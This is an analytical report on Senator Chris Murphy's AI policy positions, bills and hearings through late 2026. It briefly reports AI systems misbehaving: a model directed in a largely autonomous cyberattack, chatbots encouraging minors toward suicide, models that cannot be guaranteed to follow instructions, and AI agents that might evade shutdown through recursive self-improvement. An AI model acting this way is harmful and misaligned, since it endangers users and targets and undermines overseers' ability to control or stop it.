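Murphy's Paris speech also extended his earlier essays on loneliness. He feared that young people would become "even further lost and isolated" as "robot friends" replaced real ones. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, he widened the worry, saying that people were too quickly handing machines core purposes of human life: "conversation, friendship, creativity, problem solving", according to his office's *Murphy In Munich On AI*.

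This claim is harder to test than the one about jobs. An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant, and its effect depends on what it replaces. A teenager who talks to one instead of meeting friends becomes more isolated, but one who would otherwise have been alone may not. Even if studies found that heavy users are lonelier, the cause would remain unclear, because lonely people have more reason to seek out a companion.

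Murphy treated replacement as the likely outcome but did not show that it was under way. His argument is strongest for children, who have less experience of friendship to compare a chatbot with, and he later focused his legislation on them.

### Machines that nobody controls

In the June essay, Murphy wrote that every executive he had met had admitted to building "a machine that they could not understand or control". He did not attribute the admission to anyone in particular, so readers cannot check what each executive said.

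The claim about understanding is easy to believe. Training sets a model's parameters and no engineer writes them, so researchers can trace only some of the steps the model takes to reach an answer.

"Control" is more ambiguous. A company can withdraw a model, retrain it or restrict what it can access, but can't guarantee that it will follow instructions in every new situation. If the executives meant that they lacked this guarantee, they were describing a real and unsolved problem. Many readers would have thought they meant that no one could stop the machines any more.

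Murphy used the admission mainly as evidence of haste, writing that companies were in such a hurry that they couldn't explain how their models came to conclusions. He was partly wrong about the cause. The models are hard to explain because of how training works, and a slower company would face the same difficulty, though it would have more time to test its models before release.

By September 2026 Murphy had moved much closer to warning of catastrophe. That month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Murphy responded that AI companies were in "a blind race to build a death machine first" (The Big Picture and Beeton, *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*, 2026). He added that the problem "can easily be solved" by regulation that let research continue safely.

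The word "easily" is hard to reconcile with what he said the executives had told him. A regulator can require tests, delay a release or order a company to stop, but it can't make the company use a method of control that nobody has invented yet.

### The race with China

Before Murphy spoke, Vance had set out the Trump administration's position in Paris, where he warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple a rapidly growing industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). He also rejected the view that AI would inevitably replace the labor force. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the free-market think tank R Street welcomed the speech as a break with the Biden administration's "fear-based" policy, which in its view had treated AI more as a danger than an opportunity.

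The administration's strongest argument is that American rules bind American companies but not their Chinese rivals. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that startled the American industry. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

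Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and standards. Countries that build their systems on one supplier's technology will find it expensive to switch, so a delay of a year or two could have lasting effects. The American lead is also small. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a Stanford study from April 2026 in which Anthropic's best model led its Chinese counterpart by 2.7%. And if AI will bring the medical advances that Murphy himself expects, slowing it down means that some people will die who could have been saved.

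Murphy accepted much of the industry's argument. He wrote that he wanted to beat China, "But not at any cost", and that he wanted American standards to prevail. However, he argued that a country could reach AGI first and still lose if it wrecked its own economy and culture on the way. He also said that the industry's argument relied on a false picture of China, which was regulating AI while producing excellent models.

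Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, described three sets of Chinese rules that bear on this claim:

| Chinese rules | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (2021) | Developers file details of training data in a government registry and assess their own security; users can switch recommendations off; workers whose schedules an algorithm sets get some protection |
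| Synthetic media (2022) | Providers label generated content that could mislead the public; users register under their real names |
| Generative AI (2023 draft) | Training data and output must be "true and accurate"; providers register and assess their own security |

Murphy was right that China had adopted binding national rules early, and DeepSeek's success shows that such rules don't prevent a company from building a leading model. But he described them as covering ethics, data protection, safety and security, and left out information control, which Sheehan points out is a central goal of all three sets of rules. The rules on synthetic media, for example, require content to "adhere to the correct political direction". The final rules on generative AI were much less restrictive than the draft, which suggests that Beijing was willing to loosen its demands on a technology it wanted.

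In Paris, Murphy went further and said that the United States was less thoughtful than Beijing about "controlling the job loss". The three sets of rules don't support that, because their labor provisions protect people such as delivery workers from punishing schedules but do nothing for people AI has replaced. China's experience shows that some regulation is compatible with rapid progress, but it can't show that the regulation Murphy wants would be.

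Murphy's suspicion of the race itself has better support. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries, according to Transformer. The Chinese government has not pooled computing power for an AGI project, although the heads of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have said they are pursuing AGI. Transformer is not neutral, since its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, but the Chinese plan is public. These facts weaken the claim that America must reach AGI first regardless of the consequences. They do little to weaken Sacks's position, because his goal of selling American technology around the world makes sense even if nobody is close to AGI.

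How much regulation would hurt the United States in its competition with China depends on the rules. In Munich, Murphy proposed starting with "very easy steps" such as watermarking AI-generated content and keeping children away from chatbots. Neither step would noticeably slow a laboratory's research, so competition with China is a weak argument against them. However, they also would not save office jobs or make a powerful model easier to control. Rules strong enough to do that would probably slow American companies down, and Murphy had not yet shown that the benefits would justify the delay.

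### The exchange with Yann LeCun

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Common Dreams reported that Murphy quickly warned about unregulated AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then at Meta, replied to Murphy publicly. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into accepting rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download and run, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

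Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or a few firms in it, shapes regulation to its own advantage. LeCun had reason to question Anthropic's motives, because the company sells access to closed models and heavy compliance costs could hurt smaller competitors more. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta had invested heavily in open models. Murphy had dismissed Anthropic's ethical claims as whitewash five months earlier, but was now treating the company's account of an attack as grounds for legislation.

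A company's motive for publishing a report doesn't make the report false. Anthropic's admission was also embarrassing, because the attackers had used its own closed model. Two senators from different parties, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire and Joni Ernst of Iowa, raised the attack with the White House's cyber director on December 2. Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote that, according to Anthropic, Chinese state-sponsored hackers had directed its AI against 30 entities, including government agencies in several countries. By September 2026 AI agents had been involved in a series of hacks, so Murphy's worry now looks better founded than LeCun's suggestion that companies were inventing the danger. LeCun's warning about who would write the rules still deserves an answer.

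### An opening for Democrats

Murphy was open about the political value of the issue. He told TIME that it would be "good politics" for whichever party took the threat to jobs more seriously, and that his own party had to "make a choice". Perrigo called him a rising star among Democrats looking for a new platform after their 2024 defeat.

Polls support Murphy's view that the public is anxious about AI. About three-quarters of adults fear job losses from AI, according to an average of surveys by Brookings. Bernie Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% said that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and only 5% thought that people who represented their interests were leading its development. These polls do not show that voters will choose a candidate on this issue or that they trust Democrats more. Hawley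 was making much the same appeal from the right.

Trump made the choice between the parties clearer in September 2026, when he called the warnings about AI a "HOAX" and described himself as the only guardrail that AI needed (Colvin, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). By then, Murphy was one of many Democrats responding to the risks of AI. Governors Gavin Newsom of California and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania were taking action in their states, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia wanted inspectors in the laboratories and an international treaty. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk were also asking for more government oversight, which made it harder to portray the whole industry as opposed to regulation.

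Axios mentioned Murphy's potential presidential ambitions for 2028 in June 2025, when his position on AI was still unfashionable in Washington. He can fairly claim to have taken that position before most of his rivals, but some of them have since been more specific. After Coxon's resignation, Representative Ro Khanna of California called for a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models, while Murphy referred only to "a regulatory system" in his reply.

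In October 2026 he set out to campaign in five battleground states, a common way for a possible candidate to gain allies (Hagen, 2026, *Murphy hits US campaign trail, seeks to boost CT 'No Kings' rallies*). A stroke interrupted his work at the end of the campaign. On November 1 his office said it expected a full recovery (Parks, 2026, *Sen. Chris Murphy hospitalized after suffering stroke, office says*). A month later a spokesman said he would return in the new Congress (Hagen, 2026, *Murphy plans return to Senate next year as he recovers from stroke*). On November 24, The Big Picture and Beeton still counted him among the would-be contenders for 2028.

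## AI bills, hearings and the 2026 elections

Murphy's speeches and essays named more dangers than remedies, and the bills he backed were narrower than his warnings. In the 2025–26 Congress, he backed one bill to keep children away from AI companions and another to protect states' power to regulate AI. Other senators led both bills.

### A ban on AI companions for minors

Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. Murphy was one of four cosponsors, along with Katie Britt, Mark Warner of Virginia and Richard Blumenthal, Connecticut's other senator. Senator Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal & Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, listed three main provisions:

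- Companies could not provide AI companions to minors.
- Every companion, including those for adults, would have to disclose that it is not human and has no professional credentials.
- A company would commit a crime if it knowingly gave minors a companion that solicits or produces sexual content.

Murphy said that the bill would also hold companies criminally accountable when a product pushes minors to harm themselves.

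He justified the ban by claiming that nearly 70% of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship". That is probably a misreading, because Hawley gave a similar figure in the same release, just over 70%, for children who use these products at all. Hawley's figure includes teenagers who tried a companion out of curiosity, without replacing a friend. Murphy also cited reports of chatbots encouraging suicide, which are a better argument for the bill because they justify a safety rule even if few children are affected.

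Enforcing the ban would be awkward because a company can't keep minors out without making adults prove their age too. Age checks had already caused trouble for Murphy's first social media bill. The ban also depends on how the law defines a "companion", since a lonely teenager can confide in a general-purpose chatbot that nobody designed as a friend.

The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, where Hawley and Blumenthal have votes and Murphy does not.

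### The fight over state AI laws

Preemption, which is federal action that overrides or blocks state laws, became the main dispute over AI in Congress in 2025 because several states had begun to regulate the technology and Congress had passed no general law on it.

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Senate Republicans softened it into a condition on federal broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, with Murphy in the majority. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to preserve her state's protections for musicians, led the effort to strike it.

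Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order to pressure states over their AI laws, since a president cannot cancel state laws by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over these laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal funds, including broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

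Trump argued in the order mainly that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies down. A company that sells one chatbot nationwide must either meet the strictest state's rules everywhere or build several versions, which is harder for a start-up to afford than for Google. Trump also objected that some states were in effect regulating business beyond their borders, and that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination could force models to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently.

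Brian Schatz, joined by Murphy, responded to the order in spring 2026 by introducing the GUARDRAILS Act (Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards). The bill would block the order from taking effect, so that states that regulate AI would not lose federal money. Murphy's office listed the other Senate cosponsors as Chris Coons and Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware, Tammy Duckworth of Illinois and Andy Kim of New Jersey. Five House members introduced a companion bill. All the sponsors in both chambers are Democrats. A week before the bill was introduced, the administration had renewed its call for preempting state AI laws in its National AI Policy Framework.

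Murphy said that Trump cared only about "the profits of his billionaire buddies in the AI industry". Even if that were true, it wouldn't answer the complaint about 50 sets of rules. Schatz answered it better: he accepted that Congress had a responsibility to regulate AI, but argued that states should not be punished for acting "in the meantime". A patchwork of state laws is a good reason to pass a national law, but a much weaker one for blocking the states before that law exists.

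Murphy also said states needed to protect families from the loss of millions of jobs, chatbots that addict children, higher utility bills, and a deepening "crisis of loneliness and meaning". He did not mention that Trump had told his advisers that the law they drafted should not override state rules on child safety or data center infrastructure. This weakens his case, because those exemptions cover much of two of his concerns. But the exemptions applied only to the proposed law, not to the lawsuits or the funding conditions, which the GUARDRAILS Act was meant to stop.

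The bill was very unlikely to become law in 2026, because Republicans controlled both chambers and Trump would have had to sign the repeal of his own order. But the bill put Murphy on record as supporting state regulation of AI, at least until Congress acts.

### Munich, February 2026

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Murphy joined a panel called "Outsmarting Ourselves? Risks and Rewards of the AI Race", with academics, European officials and a Google executive. His office published an account of the panel under a headline calling for "regulation and international cooperation".

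Murphy wanted governments to work "together or separately" on rules that would prevent economic collapse and the loss of human purpose. He said that for him "victory looks like preventing the worst, more so than capturing the best". He did not propose a treaty, inspections or shared limits.

Murphy spent more time on why an American president would be unlikely to seek an agreement with China or with allies. He said AI and technology companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars in Washington and the state capitals to discourage any talk of regulation, so a president who took up the subject abroad would have to fight them at home first. This is a plausible account of American politics, but it leaves out China's side of the negotiation. China would also have to want an agreement and accept some way of checking that both countries were keeping it.

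He also warned about the concentration of power, which he had stressed less in 2025. He said Americans were frightened that a handful of companies would control enormously powerful systems, and that one person could change how a model works and so change everyone's life. This danger could arise without AGI or a machine escaping control, as long as a widely used product had an owner who answered to nobody.

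His first steps, watermarks on AI-generated content and a ban on chatbots for children, would do nothing about that. Murphy defended them by saying that they protected people without giving "advantage to one company or another". This partly answers Yann LeCun's warning that large companies would use regulation to shut out open models. But a watermarking rule is not entirely neutral, because a company that runs its own closed model can mark everything the model produces, while anyone who downloads an open model may be able to switch the marking off.

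The office's account quotes only Murphy, so it gives no sign of whether the Google executive or the European officials agreed with him.

### The hearing on AI in schools

At a HELP Committee hearing on AI in schools in mid-2026, Murphy told the witnesses that it was impossible to "overhype the damage" AI had already done to children's ability to succeed. He said children had handed over critical thinking, friendship and even moral advice to machines. He spoke as a parent and offered no broader evidence for these claims.

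Erin Mote, who runs the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, testified about "cognitive surrender", a term she credited to Wharton researchers for people's habit of handing their judgement to a machine as well as their tasks. She favored giving AI to teachers over giving it directly to children. Murphy asked what would protect the teachers. He said AI companies had "a veneer of social benefit" but their underlying motives were addiction and profit, so a company might design a teacher's tool to maximize use, just as it would a child's app.

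Mote replied that the risks were different because children's brains are still developing. She would prefer "rental car rules, 25 and over". She also wanted more training for teachers and cited figures in favor of careful use. She said learning rose by about 4.5 percentage points when a person worked with a student without AI, and by 10 points when AI supplied diagnoses or hints and the person used judgement about them. She did not name the study behind these numbers.

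Murphy thought it "a little naive" to suggest that adults were immune, although Mote had claimed only that their risk was different. His most concrete proposal of the hearing was to require experts to approve AI tools before teachers use them, just as teachers need a license before they enter a classroom. The experts would check that a product's real function was to support teaching rather than to increase usage and fees.

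According to the transcript from Senator Murphy's office, neither witness rejected the idea, but neither quite endorsed it:

| Speaker | How to keep commercial motives out of the classroom |
|---|---|
| Murphy | Experts approve a tool before teachers receive it |
| Erin Mote | Researchers measure each tool's effect on learning, states test tools in controlled trials, and educators use the results to choose |
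| Cynthia Marten, Delaware's education secretary | Teachers and school systems define what students should learn, then ask whether they learned it |

Mote was already developing such a measure with Arizona State University, and pointed to state trials in Delaware, Utah and Vermont. Under Mote's approach, a district could still buy a product that got a bad result, while Murphy's would block the sale. But Murphy's approach would require experts to keep repeating their work, because a company can change an AI product long after approval.

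His comparison with teachers also bears on preemption, because states license teachers in the United States. The trials Mote described were state projects too. If states approved classroom AI in the same way, they would rely on the powers that the GUARDRAILS Act was meant to protect.

### The book and the midterm campaign

Murphy published *Crisis of the Common Good* in 2026. The book takes its theme from his essays on loneliness and adds an economic program. According to his office, he promoted it on NBC's *Meet the Press*, where he urged Democrats to unite around "common good capitalism" and complained that the country had "become okay with" dozens of people making hundreds of billions of dollars. His objection to AI fits this argument because he sees the technology as enriching a few owners while taking over work and friendship, two of the main things that give other people's lives meaning.

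He also believed that Democrats needed a clear message on technology for the midterms. The Bulwark's *Dems to America* found this view to be common among party leaders, but they did not agree on a message. Less than three months before the election, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) criticized the party for having no stated vision for AI.

In August 2026 reporters asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates, including Murphy, about Bernie Sanders's demand that AI companies "stop building machines that humans cannot control". They also asked about a moratorium on data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Murphy's office referred them to a Substack post about his trip to Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). The passages Axios quoted came from his June 2025 essay, which answered neither question.

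About half of the Democrats asked didn't respond, and none endorsed Sanders's proposal. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing it: "A pause is fine — but then what?" Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna were willing to support some kind of pause on data centers. Voters had turned against data centers sooner than most of the candidates. In a Fox News poll, 70% opposed an AI data center in their community.

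The pressure grew in September after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Semafor reported that agreement was growing behind the scenes on a bipartisan Senate safety bill, while progressives wanted something stricter.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed the strictest bill. Unveiled on September 23, it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Murphy has no known public position on it. In his reply to Coxon, he called for regulation that would allow research to continue, but it is unclear whether a ban on superintelligence would fit that description.

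### "Existential threat"

According to a headline from his office, Murphy called AI an "existential threat" in an October 2026 interview with NBC News. The phrase alone does not show what he thought was in danger, and he and his staff had used similar words in quite different ways.

In his June 2025 essay, Murphy discussed the AI industry's claim that losing the AI market to China would be an "existential threat" to America. He wrote that the argument "feels correct on its face" (Axios, 2025), then attacked it. The "existential risks" in his office's announcement were economic and social, as were the dangers he listed in spring 2026.

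The clearest change came in September, when he accused companies of racing to build a "death machine". When he used the phrase "existential threat" a month later, he may well have been including a danger to human life, but he may also have been using a stronger term for the economic and cultural collapse he had feared all along. The phrase alone does not show that he was predicting human extinction.

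Murphy's proposed remedy is also unclear, because his September call for regulation gave no details. Neither the GUARD Act nor the GUARDRAILS Act would require powerful models to be tested before release or let the government stop their development. If Murphy did mean a threat to survival, his bills did not yet address it.

### Before the new Congress

Murphy stopped campaigning after his stroke on October 31, three days before the election. He had been a "prolific campaign surrogate" for other Democrats, according to NPR's *Connecticut Senator Chris Murphy is hospitalized with a stroke* (2026). He left the hospital within a week and went to a rehabilitation facility, so he was away from the Senate as his party began to argue over what to do with its victory.

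Democrats had won majorities in both chambers and were due to take control in January 2027. On November 12 Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced that he would challenge Chuck Schumer for majority leader, and AI quickly became an issue in the race. On November 19 John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men asking for a "day-one plan". In the letter, he proposed a Senate Select Committee on AI and independent evaluation of AI systems, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

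Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of the Senate and House. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he wanted to require independent evaluations of leading AI companies and make the companies legally liable for the risks they create. He would also prohibit recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents evade shutdown. A spokesperson for Schumer told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January.

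As far as is known, Murphy has not publicly taken a position on either committee. The outcome matters more to him than to most senators because a new committee could give him the formal role in AI legislation he lacks. Even without one, he will have more influence in the majority. If he keeps his place on Appropriations, he would be in line to chair the homeland security subcommittee, which funds the federal agency that defends civilian networks against cyberattacks.

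Any of his bills that have not become law, including the GUARDRAILS Act, will expire when the old Congress ends in early January and will have to be reintroduced. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, which would leave them four votes short of ending a filibuster. They would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Under those conditions, the GUARD Act, which Hawley and Britt already support, has a better chance than a repeal of Trump's order.
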